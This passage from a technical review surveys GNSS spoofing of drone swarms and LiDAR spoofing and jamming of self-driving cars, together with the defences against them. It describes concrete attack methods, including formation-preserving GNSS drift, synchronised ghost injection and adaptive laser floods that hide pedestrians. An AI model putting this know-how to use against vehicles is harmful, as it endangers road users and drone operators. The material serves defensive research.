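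Park and Yoo also rebuilt the method from *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023), which tests whether any arrangement of the drones fits both the reported positions and the measured distances. Their version flagged one of 60 common-shift attacks (1.7 percent), although they had set it to accept false alarms in 5 percent of normal runs.

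An attacker can come close to such a shift without knowing where the drones are. In *GNSS-WASP*, Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025) used several synchronised transmitters, one for each satellite they imitated, to move all the receivers in an area together. In a test on two real receivers a kilometre from the attack's reference point, the distance between the false positions was wrong by 0.97 metres on average. Park and Yoo scaled this error down to a simulated swarm with five metres between neighbours. The distance check detected the attack in 7 percent of runs, about the same as its false-alarm rate.

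Monitoring each drone's own residuals can still detect the drift. Park and Yoo's detector caught it in all 20 attacked flights at each speed from 2 to 20 centimetres a second, but detection alone doesn't give the drones their true positions.

### Giving some drones a reference of their own

Park and Yoo propose equipping some of the drones with an anchor, a source of absolute position that doesn't depend on satellites. The anchor could be a camera that recognises landmarks at known coordinates, or a radio that measures its distance from fixed beacons. In the three-drone example, an anchor on drone A would give (0, 0) while GNSS gave (100, 20), and the difference would immediately reveal the shift.

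The software then uses the measured distances to extend this trust to drones without an anchor:

1. It works out the formation that fits the measured distances. This leaves open where the formation is, which way it faces and whether it is a mirror image of the true one.
2. It takes three anchored drones at a time, places the formation to fit their anchor positions, and counts how many anchors agree to within 1.5 metres. It keeps the placement with the most agreement.
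3. It reads off the position of every drone.

One anchor is enough to detect a common shift, but recovering all the positions takes at least three that don't lie in a straight line, because two leave the mirror image possible. If an attacker may have compromised *f* anchors, the swarm needs at least *f* + 3 so that three uncompromised ones remain, and at least 2*f* + 1 so that most are uncompromised. It therefore needs four anchors to withstand one compromised anchor, and seven to withstand three.

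In the main test, eight simulated drones ran ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, and four of them had anchors. A false GNSS shift growing by 20 centimetres a second moved the whole swarm about 10.1 metres without setting off the autopilot's built-in alarms in any of 20 runs. The software estimated the drones' positions with a median error of 0.33 metres for those with anchors and 0.39 metres for the others. These figures do not measure how well the drones could use the estimates to fly back to their route.

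The anchors in that test were simulated readings with added noise. In five further runs, Park and Yoo used a simulated camera and image-processing software instead. They located the drones without anchors to within 7.1 centimetres during a drift of 3.2 metres. But the camera was accurate only within about four metres, because beyond that the landmarks left its view. A delivery swarm would need recognisable landmarks all along its route.

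The swarm also needs more anchors as it grows. With only three anchors, the error for drones far from an anchor was 14.5 metres in a swarm of 16 and 37.2 metres in a swarm of 128. Trying every group of three anchors takes longer in a larger swarm. At 64 drones, one update took 139 milliseconds on a single processor core, which is too slow for ten updates a second.

Recovery still worked when a minority of the anchors gave false positions. In tests with the ArduPilot software, the error was 0.31 metres with a quarter of the anchors compromised and 2.27 metres with half. In a simpler simulation with a quarter compromised, fitting the formation to all the anchors at once gave an error of 5.4 metres. The second step's search for agreement among the anchors reduced this to 0.76 metres.

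### Attackers who know about the anchors

The basic detector measures the gap between the GNSS and anchor positions on each anchored drone, and raises an alarm if the median gap is too large. But anchors can drift as well, for instance when a camera's match with the ground slowly slips. If they drift in the same direction as the false GNSS positions, the gap stays small.

Suppose the anchors can drift by one centimetre a second during an 80-second flight. Normal drift can then open a gap of 80 centimetres, so the alarm threshold has to be at least that high. An attack that starts after 20 seconds and grows by *v* centimetres a second produces a GNSS error of 60*v* by the end, but the anchors have moved 80 centimetres the same way. The gap is therefore 60*v* − 80, and it exceeds 80 only if *v* is above about 2.7 centimetres a second. A slower attack could move the swarm up to 1.6 metres unnoticed.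 In general, the slowest detectable attack is

*v*\* = 2γ / (1 − *t*ₛ/*T*)

where γ is the anchors' drift rate, *t*ₛ is the time when the attack starts and *T* is the length of the flight. In simulation, the limit rose with γ almost exactly as the formula predicts, but sensor noise added another 1.3 centimetres a second.

The improved method learns how each anchor drifts during a period known to be free of attacks, extends that trend forward and subtracts it. When all the anchors drifted in line with the attack, the simple median detected only 12 percent of attacks, and the correction raised this to 97 percent. Park and Yoo also developed a version that doesn't require a known attack-free period. It looks for a sudden change in the pace of a steady drift, and it estimated the start of the attack to within 0.4 to 3.4 seconds on average. It still needs about ten seconds of flight before the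 attack to learn the drift.

Another attacker left most of the movement until late in the flight. This delayed detection from 5.9 to 33.4 seconds but did not prevent it. The formula above assumes a constant speed, so it doesn't cover this attack. Against an adaptive attacker, the drift correction cut the undetected movement from 4.80 to 0.36 metres.

To defeat the improved system, an attacker has to either compromise at least half of the anchors, or start the attack just as the anchors begin to drift and match that drift so closely that no change of pace appears. The second option depends largely on luck unless the attacker can observe or predict the drift. Anchors of the same type may also fail together without an attacker compromising each one. In one simulation, a 10 percent rate of joint failure reduced detection from 100 to 17 percent. Adding a different type of reference helps. In all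 40 trials, this distinguished a GNSS attack from a shared anchor fault.

All this assumes that the attacker can't falsify the measured distances or the messages between drones. The first assumption may be optimistic, since Dev and colleagues list forged ultra-wideband pulses among the attacks a swarm should expect. Park and Yoo's evidence also comes entirely from simulation, without radio transmissions or real drones.

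### The trace a nearby transmitter leaves

Anchors require extra sensors, so the same researchers next looked for evidence of the attack in the raw satellite measurements. In *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax in Pseudorange* (November 2026), Park and Yoo point out that shifting every drone's apparent position by exactly the same amount would require transmitters as far away as the satellites, so a real attack can only approximate that shift. The August proof still holds for checks that use only positions and distances.

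A real satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, so its signal arrives as an almost flat wave. The wave from a transmitter a few kilometres away is noticeably curved. If the transmitter is at distance *d*, its signal travels *q*²/(2*d*) farther to reach a drone at distance *q* from the swarm's centre, measured across the signal's path, than to reach the centre itself. For a drone 45 metres from the centre and a transmitter five kilometres away, this is 20 centimetres. The attacker can't remove these differences by delaying the transmission, because the delay is the same for every drone.

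Twenty centimetres is less than the typical error of one satellite measurement, so the software combines readings from 16 drones over ten-second windows. In simulated straight flight, it detected a GNSS-WASP attack from five kilometres away in 13 to 60 percent of these windows, depending on where the satellites were. When the swarm turned in formation, the drones moved at different velocities, and the curvature also affected the Doppler shift, the change in a signal's frequency caused by motion. With receivers that measured this shift precisely, the software detected the attack in every window. The distance check that Tibaldo and colleagues suggested as a countermeasure detected the attack in at most 5 percent of windows.

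In practice, the swarm may have to turn to detect spoofing. When the simulated receiver errors persisted for two seconds or more, as real ones may, detection in straight flight fell to 12 percent or less. An attacker who knew the method and adjusted the transmitters' positions and speeds could weaken the trace by only 1.8 percent. However, the search for better positions kept each transmitter within about 11 degrees of its original direction, so it may have missed some. The attacker does better by moving the transmitters further away. In straight flight, a distance of 3.4 to 5.6 kilometres was enough to escape detection in more than half of the windows, but against a turning swarm with precise receivers the attacker needed 27 to 43 kilometres. The method can detect a nearby transmitter but can't calculate the swarm's true position, so recovery still needs anchors.

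### Searching for weak points before a flight

An attacker can also cause a crash by spoofing only one drone. Each drone in a swarm balances aims such as reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying close to its neighbours. If one drone reports a false position further to the right, a neighbour may move right to stay close and hit an obstacle it would otherwise have missed. The spoofed drone doesn't crash, which makes the cause harder to find.

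*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, June 2026) presents two tools that search for such cases in a simulator before the mission. They use fuzzing, a software testing method that finds bugs by running a program on many varied inputs. Here the inputs are which drone is spoofed and the direction and timing of the false signal.

The first tool, SwarmFuzzGraph, runs the mission once without an attack and draws a graph of how strongly each drone influences the others. It selects the most influential drone for spoofing and the drone closest to an obstacle as the likely victim, then adjusts the timing of the spoofing step by step to bring the victim closer to the obstacle. In one five-drone setting, it found an attack in 49 percent of missions, compared with 8 percent for a random search.

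The second tool, SwarmFuzzBinary, compares a mission without spoofing to one with spoofing throughout. If the victim passes the obstacle on the left in one and on the right in the other, some spoofing duration in between should make it hit the obstacle. The tool tries the midpoint, keeps the half of the range where the victim still changes sides, and repeats until it finds a collision.

Yao and colleagues ran 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and false offset, using two published swarm control algorithms. They counted a mission as a success if SwarmFuzzBinary found an attack that made a drone other than the spoofed one crash or get stuck. For the Vicsek algorithm, which prioritizes keeping the formation, the success rate rose from 28 percent with five drones and a five-metre offset to 94 percent with 15 drones and a ten-metre offset. For the Olfati-Saber algorithm, which prioritizes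 avoiding obstacles, it rose from 61 to 100 percent. Larger swarms were more vulnerable because they were denser, which left the drones less room to avoid a collision.

Designers can use the results to change the spacing or rebalance the aims, then run the search again. Measuring the distances between drones should also help, because moving one drone's reported position changes its apparent distance from the others. The simulated swarms avoided collisions using GPS alone, and many single-drone detectors ignore offsets under ten metres as ordinary GPS error. In Park and Yoo's August simulations, comparing GNSS with the recovered positions reliably identified a spoofed drone once its offset exceeded about 1.5 metres.

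The searches covered two algorithms in one simulator, without wind. A search that finds no attacks also doesn't show that a swarm is safe. SwarmFuzzGraph found none on the Olfati-Saber algorithm, but SwarmFuzzBinary later found attacks on it in most missions.

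## LiDARs that authenticate their own laser pulses

A LiDAR is better placed to authenticate its signal than a Galileo receiver, which checks a signature added by someone else, because the LiDAR emits the signal itself. If it varies its laser pulses in a way outsiders can't predict, it can compare each incoming pulse with the one it just sent and ignore any that don't match. The sensor does this before software has a point cloud to check.

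### Switching the signal off at random

In 2015 Shoukry and colleagues proposed a simple form of this idea for active sensors, which emit a signal and measure what comes back. Their scheme, PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication), switches the sensor's own signal off at random moments (the challenge) and checks what the receiver measures (the response). If the receiver still registers a signal, someone else must be transmitting. To stay hidden, an attacker would have to stop transmitting at the same moment, but no electronics can react instantly. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) added a confusion phase, intended to make it harder for an attacker to tell when the sensor's signal switches off.

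Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) got past PyCRA in *Sampling Race*. They noticed that the attacker only has to react faster than the receiver samples. A digital receiver measures the signal at intervals, which are 5 microseconds at the sampling rate in the original PyCRA paper. If the sensor goes silent just after one measurement, an attacker who stops within 5 microseconds leaves no trace in the next. A summary of this KAIST work gives the attacker's delay as 2.8 microseconds.

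The experiment used a drop counter, an infrared sensor that counts the drops in a medical infusion pump. The attack needed only cheap, simple electronics. The confusion phase doesn't help if the attacker can still detect the falling signal and react before the next measurement. PyCRA's more elaborate detector, which applies a statistical test to the received signal, also fails if the attacker's signal fades quickly enough.

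Faster sampling would leave the attacker less time, but attackers can also use faster electronics. The underlying problem is that an active sensor sends its challenge to everyone in front of it, including the attacker. KAIST researchers list two remedies: adding sensors of other types, and shielding the sensor together with whatever it measures. Shielding may suit a drop counter, but not a car's LiDAR, which has to scan an open road.

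An attacker has less time to react when the target is a LiDAR. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond and the LiDAR measures a round trip, so every microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to the measured distance. A copied pulse that came back 2.8 microseconds late would make an object appear 420 metres too far away, which is beyond the range of most car LiDARs.

### Firing at unpredictable times

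Because any delay adds distance, an attacker who waits for the LiDAR's pulse and sends back a copy can create a ghost only behind the attacking device. The first published LiDAR spoofing attack, in 2015, had this limitation. To put a ghost closer to the victim than the device, the attacker has to send the false pulse before the LiDAR's own pulse arrives. *Illusion and Dazzle* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2017) showed that false points could appear at these closer distances. Such attacks, which researchers call synchronised, are possible because older LiDARs fire in a fixed pattern, so an attacker who has picked up a few pulses can predict when the next ones will come.

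Several manufacturers now randomise the firing times, originally to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other. If the LiDAR fires earlier or later than the attacker expected by a time Δ*t*, the false point moves along the beam by

*c* × Δ*t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. An error of 5 nanoseconds moves the point by 75 centimetres, and one of 100 nanoseconds moves it by 15 metres. Each pulse is off by a different amount, so the points of a ghost car scatter along the road.

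In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) measured how well this works. Nearly all earlier studies had tested attacks on the same model, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. They tested nine LiDARs, three older Velodyne models and six newer ones from other manufacturers. Five of the newer ones randomise their firing times, and the sixth, the Hesai XT32, uses pulse fingerprinting, which the next part explains.

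With improved equipment, Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 false points into a VLP-16 scan and arranged them in chosen shapes, including legible text. A convincing fake car just ahead needs about 2,000 points, so defences that rely on attackers being unable to inject that many may fail on this LiDAR.

The VLP-16 was also the only one of the seven LiDARs in the injection tests on which researchers could draw a chosen shape. The slightly newer Velodyne VLP-32c fires two lasers at once. A false pulse reaches both receivers, so the false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance.

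The researchers estimated how random timing affects a ghost. They took the points of a simulated car up to 14 metres ahead, scattered them as each LiDAR's timing would, and ran five object detectors on the result. The detectors reported a car in 80 to 100 percent of cases without randomisation, but each detector's average fell to between 16 and 34 percent with it.

Whether the detector picked up the ghost depended heavily on its training data. The researchers compared five versions of one detector, PointPillars, trained on different driving datasets. Under random timing, the version used in Apollo detected the ghost in 10 percent of cases, while the version trained on the nuScenes dataset detected it every time. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which helps it find real cars that are mostly hidden but also lets it mistake a scattered ghost for a car.

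### Why attackers could still remove objects

An attacker can also hide a real object. In the synchronised version of this attack, the attacker makes every point on a pedestrian appear so close to the sensor that the LiDAR discards it, since most LiDARs ignore readings below a minimum distance. The attacker must make the same predictions as when creating a ghost object, and random timing and fingerprinting both prevented the attack.

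Sato and colleagues then found a cruder method that needs no predictions, which they call high-frequency removal. The attacker sends pulses at a higher rate than the LiDAR's own, so that a false pulse arrives during every measurement. If it is stronger than the real echo, the LiDAR records the wrong distance. The points scatter to random positions and no longer form the shape of the pedestrian. Random firing times can't prevent this, because the attacker can scatter the points without knowing when the LiDAR fires.

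| Feature | Ghost objects | Synchronised removal | High-frequency removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random firing times | The shape scatters, and most detectors usually reject it | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Pulse fingerprinting (XT32) | About 100 false points get through, often enough for a ghost | Stopped | Mostly stopped |
| Several lasers fired at once | The attacker can't draw an exact shape but can still create an object | Not stopped | Not stopped |

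The flood removed between 72 and 91 percent of the points in the attacked area on four LiDARs, two of which had random timing. The RoboSense Helios lost only 25 percent, mainly because its vertical field of view is unusually tall. Near the centre, where cars and pedestrians appear, it did about as badly as the others. The Ouster OS1-32 was almost unaffected, but only because the researchers had no laser diode matching its unusual wavelength. The fingerprinted XT32 lost 2 percent.

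They also simulated complete drives in which a car running Apollo approached a stationary car at 40 kilometres an hour. When the flood began 18 metres from the obstacle, the car crashed in all ten runs with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios. With the XT32 it never crashed, even when the flood began at 20 metres.

Single-frame results alone would have been misleading. Random timing on the Helios cut the removal attack's single-frame success rate by an average of 35 percent compared with the VLP-16, but the car crashed just as reliably. With the XT32, the flood still hid the obstacle from Apollo's detector in up to 32 percent of frames, but those gaps were probably too scattered to make the tracker lose the obstacle.

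### A secret spacing between two pulses

A LiDAR with pulse fingerprinting sends two pulses for each measurement and randomly varies the spacing between them. The sensor accepts returning light only if it consists of two pulses with the same spacing. Manufacturers don't publish the details, so this description is based largely on researchers' external measurements.

The XT32's fingerprinting was much better at preventing removal than at preventing ghosts. Roughly 100 false points per scan still matched the secret spacing by chance. Losing 100 points hardly changes the outline of a real car, which may consist of thousands, but adding 100 points to an empty lane can be enough for a detector to report a car. When Sato and colleagues thinned a ghost car to 100 points in simulation, the attack's average success rate fell by only 3 percent, though they assumed the attacker could put the points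 in the right places.

#### How often a flood matches by luck

The chance of a match is easy to work out with invented numbers. Let the LiDAR choose any spacing between 500 and 1,500 nanoseconds, and let it accept the second pulse up to 25 nanoseconds early or late. This gives an acceptance window of *w* = 50 nanoseconds. The attacker sends a steady stream of pulses *T* nanoseconds apart, so the time between any two of them is a multiple of *T*. A false pair passes if one of these multiples falls inside the window. The attacker doesn't know where the window is, and the probability is

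*P* = *w* / *T*, or 1 if *T* is smaller than *w*

- With pulses 500 nanoseconds apart, 10 percent of measurements contain a false match.
- With pulses 100 nanoseconds apart, 50 percent do.
- With pulses 50 nanoseconds apart, all of them do.

In the last case, a pulse always arrives in the window, wherever the window falls. The attacker therefore no longer needs to know the spacing, even though it is still secret and random.

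#### The adaptive attack

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented this explanation in their 2025 paper, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, and designed an attack around it. A laser that fires faster gets hotter and its pulses get weaker, until they can no longer outshine the real echo. Because of this heating, the ordinary flood never removed more than about 20 percent of the points on two fingerprinted LiDARs, however fast the researchers ran it.

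In the adaptive version, the attacker detects the LiDAR's scanning beam and fires at full rate only while the beam is passing over the object to be hidden. If the object lies within an area of 20 by 20 degrees, the attacker's laser can cool 97 percent of the time. This allowed a pulse rate more than 25 times that of the earlier attack. The attacker needs to know only roughly where the beam is pointing, so small random changes in the timing of individual pulses don't prevent the attack.

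The researchers tried this on three commercial LiDARs with fingerprinting and report that an attacker can remove at least 96 percent of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. The Livox Mid-360 didn't require the adaptive attack because the ordinary flood was already fast enough to match its spacing. The adaptive attack removed all of the points on the Hesai AT128 and 96 percent on the XT32, which had passed every simulated drive in the earlier study.

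The laser has less time to cool when the attack covers a wider area. Across 60 degrees, the attack removed only 38 percent of points on the XT32, but still 90 percent on the AT128. It can therefore hide a pedestrian or a car from the XT32, but not the whole road ahead. Outdoors, it made Apollo's detector miss a real car 12 metres from an XT32 for 98 percent of a 15-second test.

#### Tests on moving vehicles

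Sato and colleagues also built a device that automatically kept its laser pointed at an approaching car from up to 110 metres away. They tested different attacks on different LiDARs, and only one of the tests on a moving vehicle involved fingerprinting.

| Vehicle | LiDAR | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a human driver, 60 km/h | Livox Horizon, random timing | High-frequency removal | The detector missed a pedestrian at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away |
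| Car with a human driver, 60 km/h | AT128, fingerprinting | Adaptive removal | The detector always missed the pedestrian beyond 40 metres, and about half the time at 20 to 30 metres |
| Self-driving vehicle, up to 5 km/h | VLP-32c, neither feature | High-frequency removal | The vehicle hit an inflatable car; without the attack it stopped 7 metres short |
| Self-driving vehicle, 15 km/h | VLP-32c, neither feature | Synchronised ghost wall | The vehicle stopped and stayed there while the attack lasted |

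The ordinary flood hid the pedestrian until about 20 metres, which is roughly the distance a car needs to brake from 60 kilometres an hour, not counting reaction time. The adaptive attack did less well close up, which the researchers attribute to their device failing to pick up the LiDAR's beam in some scans. But the result at 20 to 40 metres is weak evidence either way, because the detector found the pedestrian in only about half of the frames at that range even without an attack.

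A person drove the car in both tests at 60 kilometres an hour, so those tests show what a detector would have missed, but not how a self-driving car would have reacted. The collision with the inflatable car was an end-to-end test, but it took place at walking pace and used an older LiDAR with neither random timing nor fingerprinting. None of the tests put a fingerprinted LiDAR on a vehicle that was driving itself. The researchers also couldn't test the LiDARs that companies such as Waymo build for their own robotaxis, because those aren't on sale.

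Both removal attacks resemble jamming more than spoofing, because they leave a patch of random points that hardly ever occurs in normal driving. The car should therefore be able to notice that it can't see in that direction. Sato and colleagues recommend that it then slow down, as human drivers should when they are unsure of the road ahead, but they consider recovery beyond that an open problem. Fitting several LiDARs may not help much, since manufacturers avoid letting them scan the same area to prevent interference.

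### The cost of sending more pulses

Sending more pulses strengthens a fingerprint as long as the attacker's flood of pulses is fairly sparse. Three pulses have two secret spacings, so a flood that matches each spacing half the time matches both only a quarter of the time. Once the gaps between the attacker's pulses are narrower than the acceptance window, the flood matches every spacing, however many there are.

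Extra pulses also shorten the LiDAR's range, by more than a car on a motorway can spare. Eye-safety limits cap the laser's average power, so each of *N* pulses gets only 1/*N* of the power that a single pulse would have. Because the echo weakens with the square of the distance, the range falls to about 1/√*N* of its single-pulse value. A LiDAR with a range of 200 metres using one pulse would reach 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four.

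Narrowing the acceptance window would force the attacker to fire faster, but too narrow a window rejects genuine echoes whose timing the receiver has measured slightly wrong. In their earlier study, Sato and colleagues suggest moving from the roughly 900-nanometre wavelengths common today to 1,550 nanometres, which human eyes tolerate much better, so the laser could emit more power.

### Varying the strength of the pulses as well

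Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, found a way to add a second secret without adding a pulse. Their prototype chip, which they described in October 2026, still works with pairs of pulses, but randomises both the spacing and the relative strength of the two. For each measurement it chooses a spacing Δ*t* and an amplitude ratio *r*, which is the first pulse's amplitude divided by the second's. It accepts a returning pair, with measured values Δ*t*′ and *r*′, only if

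|Δ*t*′ − Δ*t*| ≤ τ and |*r*′ − *r*| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are the permitted errors.

The chip compares the ratio of the two pulses' amplitudes because the strength of an echo depends on the object and its distance. A dark coat reflects much less light than a white van, and a distant object returns less than a near one. But both pulses of a pair travel the same path and hit the same object within a fraction of a microsecond, so they weaken by the same factor. If the LiDAR sends amplitudes of 5 and 3, the ratio is 1.67. An echo a thousand times weaker has amplitudes of 0.005 and 0.003, and the ratio is still 1.67. A dense flood of equal pulses will match the spacing, but its ratio is 1, so the chip rejects it if the tolerance ε is less than 0.67. The comparison works only while the receiver's output is proportional to the light it receives, which is no longer true if the attacker's laser saturates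 it.

Measuring a pulse's strength as well as its arrival time normally takes a converter that runs continuously and uses a lot of power. The new chip switches its converter on only around the peak of a pulse, which cuts the converter's power consumption by 99 percent. In an indoor test, the prototype measured distances of up to 120 metres to a bright target and 50 metres to a dark one.

In the attack test, the researchers aimed the LiDAR at a pedestrian 40 metres away and applied the high-frequency flood from the earlier study. Without the new check, every measurement failed and the pedestrian disappeared from the point cloud. With it, 73 percent of the measurements succeeded, enough for the pedestrian to appear.

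However, Nonaka and colleagues ran this check on recorded data, not on the chip during scanning. They scanned the scene twice under attack, with the laser at a different power level each time, and then applied the amplitude test to the raw data. They have not yet shown that the chip can send pairs of unequal pulses and check each one as it arrives. The remaining 27 percent of measurements were lost, and the experiment took place indoors.

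#### What an attacker could try next

The experiment didn't include the adaptive attack, which had defeated fingerprinting by spacing alone. An attacker who knew the design could also vary the strength of the false pulses at random. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one random pair in ten has an acceptable ratio and that the flood contains 20 pairs with the right spacing. If the pairs are independent, at least one passes in 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent of measurements. The genuine pair would also pass, and the LiDAR would have to choose between them. Nonaka and colleagues expect that matching both values at once would be very difficult in the time available. Judging by this calculation, the difficulty depends on how small the permitted errors are and how many false pulses fit into one measurement, and a test of the adaptive attack would have to establish both.

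An attacker can also relay the LiDAR's pulses by catching them and sending them back. This requires no guessing, because the copy has the correct spacing and, if the equipment is good enough, the correct ratio. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that stopping this would require other defences. Transmitting the pulses reveals the secret, which is the same weakness that defeated PyCRA. A relayed pulse can't make a ghost appear closer than the attacker's device, which rules out the most dangerous ghosts unless the device is close to the car. It might still hide an object if the LiDAR selected a strong late copy over a weaker true echo.

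Frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) LiDAR avoids some of these problems by sending a continuous beam instead of pulses. The beam's frequency changes steadily, and the sensor mixes the returning light with its own, so ordinary light from other sources has little effect. Nonaka and colleagues note that the complexity and cost of FMCW LiDAR have kept it out of much of the car market.

### Finding the real echoes in a jammed scan

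Fingerprinting tries to keep false pulses out of the measurement. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, April 2026) instead shows how to recover the scene after a flood of false pulses has reached the receiver. For each direction, a LiDAR records a full waveform, the strength of the incoming light over the whole listening time. It normally converts only the strongest peak to a distance and discards the rest. During a flood, the strongest peak is usually false, but the waveform often still contains the real echo as a weaker peak.

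Many LiDARs fire several lasers at once, which helps distinguish false pulses from real echoes. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so the same false pulses reach all the receivers at the same moments. Real echoes arrive at different times because they come from different objects, or different parts of one. False pulses also tend to be stronger and more uniform because they haven't bounced off anything.

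Yoshida and colleagues trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to label each part of a waveform as background, real echo or attack. The software deletes the parts labelled as attack and takes the strongest remaining peak. They also tried a simpler method, averaging the waveforms recorded at the same moment and subtracting the result from each, but it left remnants of the false pulses and weakened the real echoes.

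Because recordings of attacked waveforms hardly exist, the researchers made their own. They turned ordinary point clouds from two public driving datasets back into waveforms and added simulated floods with slightly irregular timing. A point counted as recovered if it was within half a metre of its true distance along the beam:

| Method | nuScenes data | KITTI data |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3% | 3% |
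| Subtracting the average, 5 lasers at once | 38% | 30% |
| PULSAR-Net, 1 laser at a time | 68% | 73% |
| PULSAR-Net, 5 lasers at once | 86% | 90% |

Going from one laser to five added 17 or 18 percentage points, but going up to 225 added almost nothing more. The network recovered most points even with one laser, so it must also be relying on the shape and strength of the pulses, which an attacker could alter.

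For the physical tests, the team worked with a major LiDAR supplier on a sensor that outputs its full waveforms and fires 96 lasers at once. They attacked it with the ordinary high-frequency flood, both while it stood still and while it was on a car travelling at up to 30 kilometres an hour. The attack hid nearly all the vehicles in view. After reconstruction, a standard detector found 92 percent of them when the sensor was stationary and 73 percent when it was moving. These are good results for a network trained only on simulated attacks. However, the team had no unattacked recording of the same drives for comparison, and the detector might have missed some of the remaining 27 percent anyway.

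The network processed about 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card. That is fast enough for driving software, which typically works at 10 to 20 scans a second, but a car would need that much computing power on board and a LiDAR that outputs its waveforms. Yoshida and colleagues suggest running the network only when a simpler detector picks up jamming.

The approach doesn't rely on a secret that an attacker could match or relay. An attacker who knows exactly how it works still has to light up all the receivers with one beam, and making the false pulses differ between receivers would be hard from the roadside. The physical tests didn't include the adaptive attack, which packs far more pulses into each waveform and so leaves fewer gaps where a real echo could stand out. It may be impossible to reconstruct an echo that coincides with a stronger pulse or arrives while the receiver is saturated.

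## Software checks on LiDAR data and on camera-LiDAR fusion

False points that get past a LiDAR's own defences end up in the point cloud. Software can still check whether these points make physical sense and compare them with what the camera shows, without requiring a new LiDAR.

### A solid car blocks the laser

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) investigates why 60 false points were enough in an earlier attack to make Apollo report a car just ahead, when a real car at that distance returns about 2,000. Detectors learn to recognise real cars that return few points because they are far away or mostly hidden. The researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from the KITTI driving dataset and moved them to five to eight metres in front of the LiDAR, with nothing in between. Three detectors, including Apollo's, still reported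 every one as a car, with almost unchanged confidence. The result was the same for 100 distant cars, which showed that the detectors had not learned that a car so close and in plain view must return more points.

An attacker can imitate the sparse points of a hidden car without knowing anything about the detector. With more than 60 fake points, the detectors reported a car at the chosen spot in over 80 percent of scenes. Nearly all of these tests added the points to recordings in software. Retraining two of the detectors on data that included fake cars lowered the attack's success rate only from 84 to 70 percent on one and from 88 to 80 percent on the other. Both detectors also became worse at finding real cars that were hard to see.

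CARLO, the first of two defences that Sun and colleagues proposed, leaves the detector unchanged and checks each car it reports. It relies on the fact that a pulse returning from 20 metres away must have crossed 20 metres of empty air. There are two tests:

- The laser penetration test looks at all the points in the direction of the reported car and calculates the share that lie behind it, *g* = *N*(behind) / *N*(all). A solid car stops most pulses, so *g* is small.
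- The free space test divides the box that the detector has drawn around the car into 25-centimetre cells, and calculates the share *f* that pulses have passed through. The near side of a real car hides most of the interior, so *f* is also small.

Suppose 2,000 pulses travel towards the box and 60 of them appear to return from a ghost car. The other 1,940 reach the road or buildings behind the box, so *g* is 0.97. If the car were real and 100 pulses passed through its windows, *g* would be 0.05.

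The free space test separated real cars from fake ones cleanly, but it took about 100 milliseconds per car, roughly as long as detection. The penetration test took 5 milliseconds, but points on the ground made real and fake cars harder to tell apart. CARLO therefore runs the penetration test first and uses the free space test only for unclear cases, which brings the average to 8.5 milliseconds. CARLO cut the attack's mean success rate from about 80 percent to 5.5 percent. At least 99.5 percent of the cars it rejected were fake, and the real ones were all at least 40 metres away.

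The second defence, sequential view fusion, changes the detector. Most detectors use a 3D or top-down view, in which a hidden car and the object hiding it may be far apart. In the front view, seen from the LiDAR's position, the two are next to each other, and the points of a fake car look scattered. Earlier designs combined both views, but their results depended mostly on the 3D view, and the attack worked as well as before. In the new design, one network first uses the front view to estimate each point's probability of belonging to a vehicle, and the 3D detector then receives the points with these probabilities. The attack's mean success rate fell to 2.3 percent. The change required retraining the detector and lowered its accuracy on moderately difficult cars by two to three percentage points.

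Sun and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. Against CARLO, the attacker tried to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less empty space. Against sequential view fusion, the attacker tried to raise the points' probabilities, but their average stayed below 0.2, compared with 0.73 for real vehicles. Neither attack worked, but both could only move and rotate a fixed cluster of points as a whole. Sun and colleagues took this method from the earlier attack on Apollo, a kind of reuse that Tramèr and colleagues criticised.

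The tests also assumed that an attacker could inject at most 200 points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that with around 1,500 points, a ghost car might be impossible to tell from a real one, and that braking would then be the safer choice. Sato and colleagues later injected well over 1,500 points on an older LiDAR.

### Checking a car piece by piece

Fixed rules have trouble with real cars that are close but mostly hidden, because these also have few points for their distance. In *Exorcising "Wraith"*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead trained a neural network to learn the relationship between points and distance. Their software divides the scene into columns one metre square. The network takes the points in each column and their distance from the LiDAR, and predicts whether the column contains part of a real object. The software deletes a reported car if the share of its columns that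 pass is below a threshold of 50 or 60 percent, depending on the setting. Training requires only ordinary labelled driving data and no examples of attacks.

In tests with three attacks and three detectors, this defence removed at least 70 percent of the fake cars in most cases, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30 percent with a similar loss of accuracy. CARLO did better against Sun and colleagues' attack, which it was built to stop, than against the others, and this partly explains the low attack success rates with CARLO. In simulated drives with Apollo, the new defence cut the attack's success rate in fooling the detector from 54 percent to zero. Sudden stops for a fake car fell from two in 15 runs to none, but 15 runs are too few to say much about the effect on driving.

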